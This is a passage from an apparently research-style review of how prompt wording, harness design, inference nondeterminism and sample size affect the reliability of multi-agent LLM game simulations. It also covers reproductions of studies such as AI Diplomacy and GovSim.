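The three personas also differ slightly in wording. For example, the bulleted version turns a description of the player into a series of commands, which may matter more than the layout. Knowing this hardly helps someone repeating the study, because most people would treat the versions as the same persona.

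### Framing and memory

For the framing test, Ye and colleagues reworded the rules but kept the payoffs and the prose persona. The moral version presented a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player. The risk version described cooperation as safer than defection, which is arguably wrong, since a defector always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator may earn nothing. This version made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more cooperative and DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly less.

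Comparing the neutral version with the persona experiment provides an unplanned test of wording. GPT-5.2 with the prose persona cooperated 98% of the time in the persona experiment. Its rate in the neutral version was at most 81%, because the moral version raised it by 19 percentage points and a rate can't exceed 100%. Both prompts used the same persona and described an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but the framing experiment worded the rules differently and told the model to maximise its total points. These differences probably explain the gap of at least 17 percentage points.

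The memory test presented earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. Ye and colleagues concluded in May that the format had only small effects. That seems right for three models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's 13.8-point difference is better described as unresolved. All four formats also kept the complete history, so the test doesn't cover agents that have to shorten or discard their memories, as they do in AI Village.

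Ye and colleagues tested the effect of memory in a simulated social network, where 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured how much agents interacted with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from 0 (random mixing) to 1 (complete separation). In the October paper, giving agents a memory of four rounds of posts instead of two raised this measure by 0.06 to 0.09 for three models and had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2.

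For GPT-5.2, the other settings that affected clustering differ between the two papers. In May, raising the number of posts an agent sees from five to ten increased clustering by 0.030, and making agents active more often had no detectable effect. In October, the same increase in posts had an effect of 0.001 (95% interval −0.018 to +0.021), and more frequent activity increased clustering by 0.068. Ye and colleagues used different statistical tests in the two papers, but that can't explain why the estimates changed. Either the simulation or the model served under the name GPT-5.2 may have changed.

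### The proposed audit

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a claim before drawing it from a simulation. Their checklist, called TRAILS, covers eight kinds of design choice, such as the model or the network, and five kinds of presentation, such as format or the order of instructions. The audit has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would have to remain true for it to hold.
2. List the changes to test, and decide which ones are relevant to the phenomenon and which are mere implementation.
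3. Fix the number of runs and the criterion for success before seeing results.
4. Report how much each change matters.
5. Restrict the claim accordingly, as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

When tested on GPT-5.2, the claim of stable cooperation was sensitive to implementation. In the October paper, the evidence that the social network forms echo chambers was inconclusive, because the changes in clustering didn't show whether the network had crossed a specified threshold for an echo chamber. That result is a good reason for step 3.

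Step 2 leaves the most room for disagreement. Ye and colleagues treat persona format as an implementation detail but game framing as relevant, so by their classification a 19-point shift from moral language only narrows the claim. A game theorist might reply that only the payoffs should matter, in which case the shift counts against the claim. Registering the classification in advance at least prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the results.

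A full audit would be far too expensive for most volunteers. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism, trying several alternatives for each, and testing more than one model family before generalising.

### AI Diplomacy

In AI Diplomacy, unlike in the experiments above, the text given to the models determined whether they could play the game at all. Seven language models negotiate and then secretly submit orders for armies and fleets on a map of Europe in 1901. According to the rules from Every, the media company that launched the project, a unit can hold its position, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. The first power to own 18 of the 34 supply centres wins.

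The developers began by giving the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, according to Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025). Games froze, and the models chose seemingly random moves, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, a collaborator, then asked whether a person could play from that text. A person obviously couldn't, so the team rewrote it as plain summaries of who controlled what and which territories were connected. They also gave each model a private diary and ratings of its relationships, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally.

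*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting harness. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres to capture, with routes to them. It also lists legal orders. With this text, models of 24 billion parameters could reliably finish games for about $1 per game.

To find out which parts of the text helped, the team replayed a single turn between 30 and 120 times, which uses about one-eightieth of the tokens of full games. A short repeated list of possible moves increased the share of orders that succeeded, as did an explanation of support orders with 12 examples. Leaving out the history of earlier orders also helped, but this result covers only orders within one turn. Over a whole game, a model without that history might still be worse at noticing that an ally keeps breaking promises.

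The team also tried to make the models less passive. The table shows the share of hold orders from Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

| Instructions | Hold orders |
|---|---|
| Starting version | 58.9% |
| Version 1: support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2: nearly every hold is a wasted turn | 40.8% |
| Version 3: holding never wins, and each turn must aim to capture a centre | 24.1% |

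On their own, these figures mainly show that the model follows instructions. They may also include failures as well as cautious choices, because the software enters a hold when a model gives no valid order after a retry. The win rate is better evidence of improved play. With version 3, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

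### Prompts tuned on the test

Rewriting an unreadable board fixes a flaw in the test, because models can't show strategy if they can't tell where their units are. Telling the models to attack is closer to coaching. When a team watches a model play, changes the instructions and tests it on the same game again, the score depends on the model, the team's knowledge of the game and how many attempts the team made.

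Picking the highest-scoring of several prompts inflates its score even if they are all equally good. If ten prompts each have a true win rate of 50% and a team plays ten games with each, the highest-scoring prompt will win 7.4 games on average. Duffy and colleagues describe only three revisions, so this kind of luck probably explains little of their improvement.

More seriously, the instructions may suit particular opponents. In the project's standard test, the model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, and many small models use more than half their orders to hold. Constant attack may work well against passive neighbours and badly against stronger ones. Testing the finished prompt from other starting positions and against more aggressive opponents would show how much of the improvement carries over.

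A team can at least choose its prompt on some tasks and score it on others. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, scored optimised prompts for forecasting bots on a test set of 230 questions. With GPT-4.1-nano, the original prompt scored −6.4 and the better of two optimised prompts scored 11.7, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0. Separate tasks are harder to arrange for a board game, but a team can test its prompt against new opponents instead.

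When Duffy and colleagues compared models, they used simpler prompts instead of their aggressive ones, to capture how the models play without special help. Even the simpler prompts included advice to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and Duffy and colleagues describe them as the product of months of testing. Any usable prompt for a game this complicated probably includes some coaching. In the comparison, o3 led Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), while the models' averages ranged from about 29 to 41, so a modest difference in how the two respond to coaching could reverse their order.

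Models seem to respond differently to changes in the prompt. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), an aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a formidable one, while Claude Sonnet 4 was already strong without it. Every shows results for both kinds of prompt, from 20 games as France against weaker opponents, which is more informative than either score alone. Teams that tune prompts for each model should also report how much effort they put into each one.

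### Does it matter that prompts have no population?

Chupilkin (2026) takes a different view of robustness in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. Agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. An agent's outcomes, from best to worst, are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack and being the only one not to attack. Chupilkin compared a two-player baseline with three variations, running 20 games per model in each of the four setups, for a total of 320. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, with some entries calculated from the reported differences.

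| | Baseline | Three players | Known end after 10 rounds | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

The order of the four conditions stays the same whichever model Chupilkin leaves out. But he adapted one basic prompt for each variation and didn't test rewordings. He argues that requiring robustness to every possible prompt is unreasonable, because there is no defined population of prompts to sample from and even a trivial change in wording may create a theoretically different experiment. He thinks results should be stable within the chosen design and across meaningful variation, such as different models.

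Nobody can draw a random sample of all possible prompts or calculate a margin of error for them, but that doesn't make one prompt enough. Language models have no well-defined population either, yet leaving out each of four models in turn is still a useful check. If a single fair rewording reverses a result, that shows the result depends on wording, even without any sampling theory.

Dropping models from an analysis can't reveal a quirk of the prompt, because every model received the same one. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, bullets reduced cooperation in all four models. A researcher who had written only the bulleted version could have dropped any model without noticing that the format reduced cooperation.

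Researchers can also define a narrower population of prompts themselves. They could ask several people who haven't seen the results to write the same rules in their own words, then sample from those versions. Shimao and colleagues' 19 rewritten scenarios, which kept every fact, are a small example. The conclusions would apply only to prompts written that way, but they would still be broader than conclusions drawn from a single prompt.

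Open competitions provide another population of prompts, written by the people who entered. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was associated with better outcomes on all the main measures across the entries in a large negotiation contest. But the entries differed in strategy as well as wording. In one example from MIT Sloan, the entrant told an agent called Therapist 2.0 to build rapport and then get as much value as it could. Such a contest can show which approaches tend to succeed, but it can't isolate the effect of wording, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways.

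Chupilkin's concern about theoretical equivalence is stronger. The risk framing above, for example, arguably changed the game's meaning. His "known end" condition is also a small change of text, since all games stopped after ten rounds and only the information given to the agents differed. With that change, Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game, as the theory of finitely repeated games would predict. Someone has to judge which rewordings preserve the rules, the payoffs and the agents' information, but this is usually manageable. Reordering the payoff list, for instance, preserves all three.

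### Changes in size and changes in sign

Ye and colleagues' results don't refute Chupilkin's, because they concern the overall level of cooperation and his concern differences between conditions. For a wording $w$, the effect of a treatment such as public messages is

$$\Delta_w = Y_w(\text{treatment}) - Y_w(\text{baseline}),$$

where $Y_w$ is the share of games that end in war. A new wording could raise both shares by 20 points and leave $\Delta_w$ unchanged. If $\Delta_w$ varies between −10 and −40 points, the claim that messages reduce war survives, but Chupilkin's estimate of 22.5 points applies only to his prompt. If it is −20 under one wording and +15 under another, even the general claim fails.

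A change in the baseline rate can also change how large an effect is possible. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the baseline, so messages couldn't reduce its rate. If a reworded prompt made it more aggressive, messages might reduce how often it went to war.

Some of Chupilkin's findings seem more likely than others to hold if the prompt is reworded. Adding a third player makes war more likely even if each agent's behaviour stays the same. If every agent attacks in the first round with probability 0.5, two agents go to war 75% of the time and three do so 87.5% of the time. A rewording would have to make agents considerably more peaceful in the three-player game to reverse that effect. All 80 games with a known end led to war, so the direction of that effect would probably hold too. The effect of messages comes almost entirely from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, because GPT-5's reduction was one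 game in 20.

Of the 231 wars in the study, 203 began in the first round, before agents had any history to read. A researcher could therefore test the messages under dozens of wordings using little compute, by collecting only first moves instead of playing complete games.

The same distinction applies to model rankings. In an example with invented win rates, models A and B each play 200 games against the same fixed opponents under each of three prompts.

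| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 54% | 40% | 52% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| A's lead (points) | +12 | +4 | −13 | +1 |

A's lead changes in size between prompts 1 and 2 and changes sign with prompt 3. The standard error of each lead is about 5 points, so the lead of 4 could be chance, but the reversal between prompts 1 and 3 almost certainly isn't. As with harnesses, playing more games with one prompt wouldn't help.

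Chupilkin's check works well here if it leaves out prompts instead of models. Without prompt 3, A leads by 8 points on average, and without prompt 1, B leads by 4.5. The tie across all three prompts depends on which ones the evaluators happened to include. If each model uses its best prompt, A wins by 9 points, which is the relevant comparison for a team that will tune its own instructions. If each uses its worst, B wins by 10, which matters more to someone who will write one prompt and not revise it.

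## Running the same setup again

A group can rerun its own code with the same model, harness and prompts and still get a different score. Liu and Han's 11-point gap between two harnesses disappeared on a rerun. Evaluators can control only some of the causes of these differences, and the usual size of the differences determines how many runs a comparison needs.

### Why identical requests get different replies

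A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature setting is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be picked, and at temperature zero the software always picks it. Repeated runs would then produce identical replies if the scores were also identical each time.

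The scores vary slightly because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main engineering account of the problem, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

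Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU) gives results that match to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also computes exactly the same scores. Engineers often attribute differences between repeated runs to the GPU's many cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this explanation mostly wrong for language models.

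A hosted service processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size changes with how busy the service is, which an outside evaluator can neither see nor control. In a large batch, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of the additions.

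Most rounding differences have no effect, because the best token leads by a wide margin. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

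Routing can also cause differences. A provider may run one model on several kinds of machine, and the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on a different GPU or software version. An intermediary may also send successive requests to different companies, whose settings can differ, as Epoch AI found. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, fixed the provider for each model to avoid this. During that study, an outage at one provider had produced malformed replies unrelated to the agent.

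### Seeds, and a remedy on the server

Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The output can still differ if the token probabilities change, because the same draw can then select a different token. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the usual sampling function also gives different results when the batch changes, even with a seed.

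Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the model reads 1,000 stored tokens, the software always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces based on how many cores are idle. With this change, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

The remedy makes the model slower. In a test with 1,000 short replies from a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, reduced the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. It also replaced the sampling function with one that adds noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends on the seed but not on the batch, so the same input and seed always produce the same token, even above temperature zero. The version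 LMSYS released in September 2025 didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open models.

Only the server's operator can apply this remedy, so it doesn't help a volunteer who rents access to a commercial model. Even with an open model, another group may get different text if it uses different hardware or a different software version. The remedy is most useful for debugging and for exact reruns on the same machines.

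An exact rerun also adds nothing to an estimate of how well the agent performs. If a deterministic agent wins one game, replaying it 100 times with the same seed gives 100 wins but no more evidence than the first. A group that controls the server can run games with 100 different seeds and publish the seeds. Others with the same setup could then replay any game, and the spread of results across seeds would show how much luck affects them.

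### How much repeated scores vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* provides the largest set of reruns. It covers three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs picked at random would usually be closer, since the median standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average gap of about 1.7.

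The table shows the results for one of the harnesses, R2E-Gym, as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero for repeatability didn't reduce the spread of scores for any model in either harness. The apparent increases may be due to chance, since a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 15 points.

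Scores vary more when a benchmark has fewer tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested models that wrote and revised their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with undisclosed rules. One finished harness was evaluated ten times on the same 20 games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4 out of 100, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. The median standard deviation for a single game was 18.8 points. Averaging 20 such games should leave a standard deviation of about $18.8/\sqrt{20} = 4.2$ points, close to the observed 4.0.

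The original evaluation of that harness had given 53.6, the second-highest of the ten scores. Lehmann and Vahdati chose it for repetition after seeing the results, and a version picked after a large improvement has probably had some good luck. Their main conclusion about it still holds, because all ten scores are far above the 20.4 of the model's first attempt. The average improvement across all 27 series of harnesses was only 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so it could be chance. (They ran the original evaluation in August and the other nine in September, and can't rule out hidden changes by the provider.)

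### Different records, similar averages

In multi-agent games, two runs can differ in many details and still support the same conclusion. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a lottery may wipe out everyone's remaining money.

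Huynh and colleagues sent a seed with every request, but the service didn't guarantee identical text. They counted two games as the same only if all six players made the same ten moves in both. At temperature zero, ten games with the same settings produced 5.5 distinct records on average, compared with 6.6 at a temperature of 0.7. The number of distinct records probably varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 2 units in almost every round at the higher temperature, so many of its games must have been identical.

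Average contributions hardly changed. At temperature zero, all five models' average totals were within 0.3 units of their original values, on a scale from 0 to 40. In a repeat at 0.7, the largest change was 0.5 units. Finer patterns were less reliable. Grok 4.20 had seemed to contribute more when the risk of losing everything was higher, but this pattern didn't reappear in the repeat, and Huynh and colleagues don't treat it as a stable response.

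Reusing seeds can repeat an unlucky set of draws. Their lottery used the same ten random numbers in every condition, and all ten were below 0.47, so every group that missed the target at a risk of 50% or more lost its money. In the main set of games, failed groups lost everything 96 times, compared with 69 expected from the stated risks. Repeating the experiment with the same ten numbers would have repeated much of that excess. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each game by its expected payoff instead of the actual draw.

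The amount of variation also depends on the prompt. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran 50-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies of the same model. Their measure is 0 when both players always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. When Qwen2.5-32B gave only its move, all ten games scored 2.00. When it first reasoned privately, the average was 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.94. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for that average, so most games must have scored near 0 or 2.

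Ten identical games don't prove that a model always behaves the same way. If 25% of its games turned out differently, about 6% of ten-game sets would still include none of those games.

### How small differences grow

One changed token affects everything an agent writes afterwards, and such a change is more likely in a longer run. If two runs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they will still be identical after 20,000 tokens only about 14% of the time.

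*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* shows that most runs diverge much earlier. In the paper's simpler harness, two runs of DeepSWE-preview at the recommended temperature typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero they diverged at the 56th token, still within the first 1% of the trajectory.

In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning about a repair to Django, a web framework. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched only one file, on the assumption that it was the right one, and put its change in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The first tokens that differed have almost the same meaning, but they led to different commands, so the model had different results to work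 from in each run.

Longer runs don't necessarily have more variable scores, because an agent may have more chances to recover from a mistake. The paper predicts that variation increases with length but doesn't compare short tasks with long ones. Its harnesses also kept the full history, while agents in the AI Village rewrite their memories. In the Village, a small difference between runs could become permanent if it gets into a summary, or disappear if it is left out.

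The rules of a game can also magnify a small difference. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target of 120 units, but they usually contributed exactly that amount. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six seats, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. A shortfall of 2 units was enough to make the group fail. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to contribute slightly too much, so they could still reach the target without that last contribution. Final results are therefore likely to be more stable across reruns when they aren't close to a threshold.

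### Forcing the agent down a fixed path

A harness can restrict an agent so tightly that its runs have few opportunities to diverge. Dhage built one that takes the agent through four fixed steps, allows one tool at each step, checks the results and limits retries. Two small open models calculated expected losses on loans and classified contract clauses, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record.

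| Task and model | No restrictions | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contracts, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contracts, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixed steps made the records significantly more alike in one case and less alike in two, with no clear effect in the fourth. Dhage traced the mixed results to the free-text plan that each agent wrote before starting. The tools, their order and the final outputs were already nearly constant in successful runs, but the strict comparison counted two records as different if one plan contained "load_document" and the other "Load Document".

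Dhage then required a plan in a fixed format and checked it before the agent could use any tool. The log now stored a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own words, so it no longer showed differences in wording. Much of the rise to 98–100% therefore comes from the change in logging. At least 97% of runs had succeeded without this step, so the agents' results were already fairly consistent.

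The approach also suits these tasks unusually well, since both have one correct sequence of steps. In Diplomacy or Secret Mafia, however, most of the game is choosing what to do next. A harness that made those choices would make the records more repeatable by removing the behaviour the evaluators want to study.

### Separating task variance from run variance

An average score is uncertain partly because the agent's results vary from run to run, and partly because the benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks. DeepSWE-preview's results show both effects. In R2E-Gym it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, so the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

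Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure the balance between the two with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, which reflects differences in difficulty, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeated runs of the same task. An ICC of 1 means that every task gives the same result each time. Most models ran 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of retrieving facts from several documents. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures. Both models had web search.

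| Model and test | Accuracy | $\sigma_b^2$ | ICC | Implied $\sigma_w^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA level | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, hardest GAIA level | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.629 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.735 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.496 | 0.09 |

The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across the three GAIA levels. On the hardest level, GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o, even though GPT-5's results varied about twice as much from run to run. GPT-4o's results were repeatable because it failed almost every question almost every time, but its ICC was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign of greater consistency, but the ICC alone can mislead. They sensibly recommend publishing the variance between runs as well.

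They also found that the ICC takes 8 to 16 runs to stabilize on easier questions and at least 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Most of this decline probably comes from a correctable bias. Their formula counts all variation between question averages as differences in difficulty, but with two runs per question, each average still contains half of the run variance. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ from the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ would remove most of the error.

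With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, one run gives a standard error of 9.9 points and 64 runs give 7.9. Even unlimited runs would only lower it to 7.8, because 26 questions are a small sample. Another formula in the same paper, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(nT)}$ for an average score $\mu$, treats all 1,664 answers as independent. It gives 1.2 points, less than a sixth of the correct figure. The paper's published interval for this score, from 28% to 60%, is consistent with the larger standard error.

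Adding new tasks usually lowers the standard error more than repeating the same ones. Suppose a group can run 400 attempts and the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

The task term drops out if the question concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, such as whether a rerun agrees with the original. The standard error for GPT-5's 26 questions then falls from 6.0 points with one run to 0.8 with 64. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference between two agents in this narrower case. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points requires nine runs per agent, and a difference of 1 point requires 36. By the same calculation, one run per agent can be enough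 to detect a large difference, but the standard deviation must then come from another source because it can't be estimated from a single run.

To generalise a comparison of two agents to new tasks, evaluators should calculate the difference between the agents' scores on each task and estimate the uncertainty from how much those differences vary. Variation in task difficulty that affects both agents equally then adds no uncertainty to the comparison.

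### Counting games, not turns

Huynh and colleagues' 3,950 games contain 187,000 decisions by models, but the researchers treat each game as one observation because the players in a game see the same history and respond to each other. A single chance event, such as one player contributing 4 units in the first round, can affect every later decision in the game.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If a game contains $m$ decisions and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, they are worth

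$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent decisions. A six-player, ten-round game has 60 decisions. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth fewer than five independent ones. Treating all 60 as independent would make the standard error about 3.6 times too small.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's most variable condition, most games were either largely cooperative or largely uncooperative, so the rounds within a game must have been very similar. The ten games therefore provide little more than ten independent observations, even though they contain 500 rounds. The standard error of the average score is $0.94/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2.

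Even whole games aren't independent if agents carry memories from one to the next, as they do between goals in the AI Village. A tournament can avoid this by resetting the agents between games.

### How many games a comparison needs

In a seven-player game with one winner, such as Agent Island, equally strong players each win one game in seven, or 14.3%. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 20%. The number of games needed to tell it from an average player is approximately

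$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the chance level and $p_1$ is the agent's true win rate. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the calculation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.350 + 0.84 \times 0.400)^2}{0.0571^2} \approx 320.$$

In 320 games, an average player would win about 46 and the better agent about 64. An average player would reach 58 wins about 2.5% of the time (the other half of the 5% covers unusually low totals). The better agent would reach 58 about 80% of the time, and the rest of the time its result would not distinguish it from an average player.

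Larger differences need far fewer games.

| True win rate | Games needed to tell it from 1 in 7 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 320 |
| 25% | 96 |
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 18 |

The last figure is rough, because the formula is less accurate for small samples. Comparing two agents takes more games than comparing one agent with a known chance level, since both win rates are uncertain. Telling an agent that wins 20% of its games from one that wins 14.3% would take about 680 games per agent, in separate samples. Evaluators who only want to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points need about 96 runs if the rate is near 50%.

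By this standard, 152 games in Agent Island were more than enough to show that GPT-5.5 wins more often than chance, since it won 45% of them. Kimi K2.5 won 21 of its 199 games, and chance alone would give about 28. An average player would finish at least that far above or below 28 about 13% of the time, so even 199 games don't show that Kimi K2.5 was below average.

A win rate also depends on the opponents. As with tasks and runs, spreading the 320 games across many groups gives a better estimate of the win rate against the wider field than playing them all against the same six.

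## Repeating a study later, after the models have changed

More runs average out random variation, but only while the model stays the same. A group that repeats a study a year later may find that the model has changed or no longer exists. Several groups have revisited two multi-agent simulations from 2024, a fishing game and a negotiation, and their findings show how hard it can be to explain why a result has changed.

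### Five agents and a lake

Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. In the fishing scenario, five copies of a model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch. After seeing everyone's catch, they talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so the group can last all 12 months.

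The original study's two main claims were that only the largest models kept the resource from collapsing, and that weaker ones did much better with a "universalization" prompt describing what happens if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They had the original code and prompts, so they had to guess very little, although some setup files didn't work at first. To save money and computing time, they left out the Claude models, three large open-weight models and the other two scenarios, and ran each setup three times.

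The table shows the average number of months the resource lasted. The last column is for a scenario Curvo and colleagues added, in which housemates have to remove trash before it piles up.

| Model | Fishing | Fishing, universalization prompt | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | not tested |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
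| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Both claims held in the fishing scenario, though the prompt didn't help the Llama-2 models. Three runs are very few, since surviving all three rules out only survival rates below about 37%. But the results weren't close. Failing groups emptied the lake within two months, and GPT-4-turbo earned the maximum possible amount every time. The original study's best model survived in fewer than 54% of its runs, but that rate probably covers all three original scenarios. Curvo and colleagues repeated only one, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

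The trash scenario limits the first claim more than Curvo and colleagues acknowledge. They describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishing scenario, yet eight of 11 models survived every run with trash, compared with three of the same 11 with fish. If the two games are equivalent, small models fail at the fishing story rather than at sharing in general.

Two other groups returned to GovSim. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original claims about model size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that newer small models, particularly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource. Curvo and colleagues reproduced the 2024 result with the old models, so the claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource seems to have been true of the models available then but to no longer hold.

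The second claim also needs a new explanation. Silverio et al. confirm that the universalization prompt helps, but attribute most of the gain to the numbers in it. The prompt states the sustainable limit, so an agent can stay within that limit without reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

### Six parties and a sports complex

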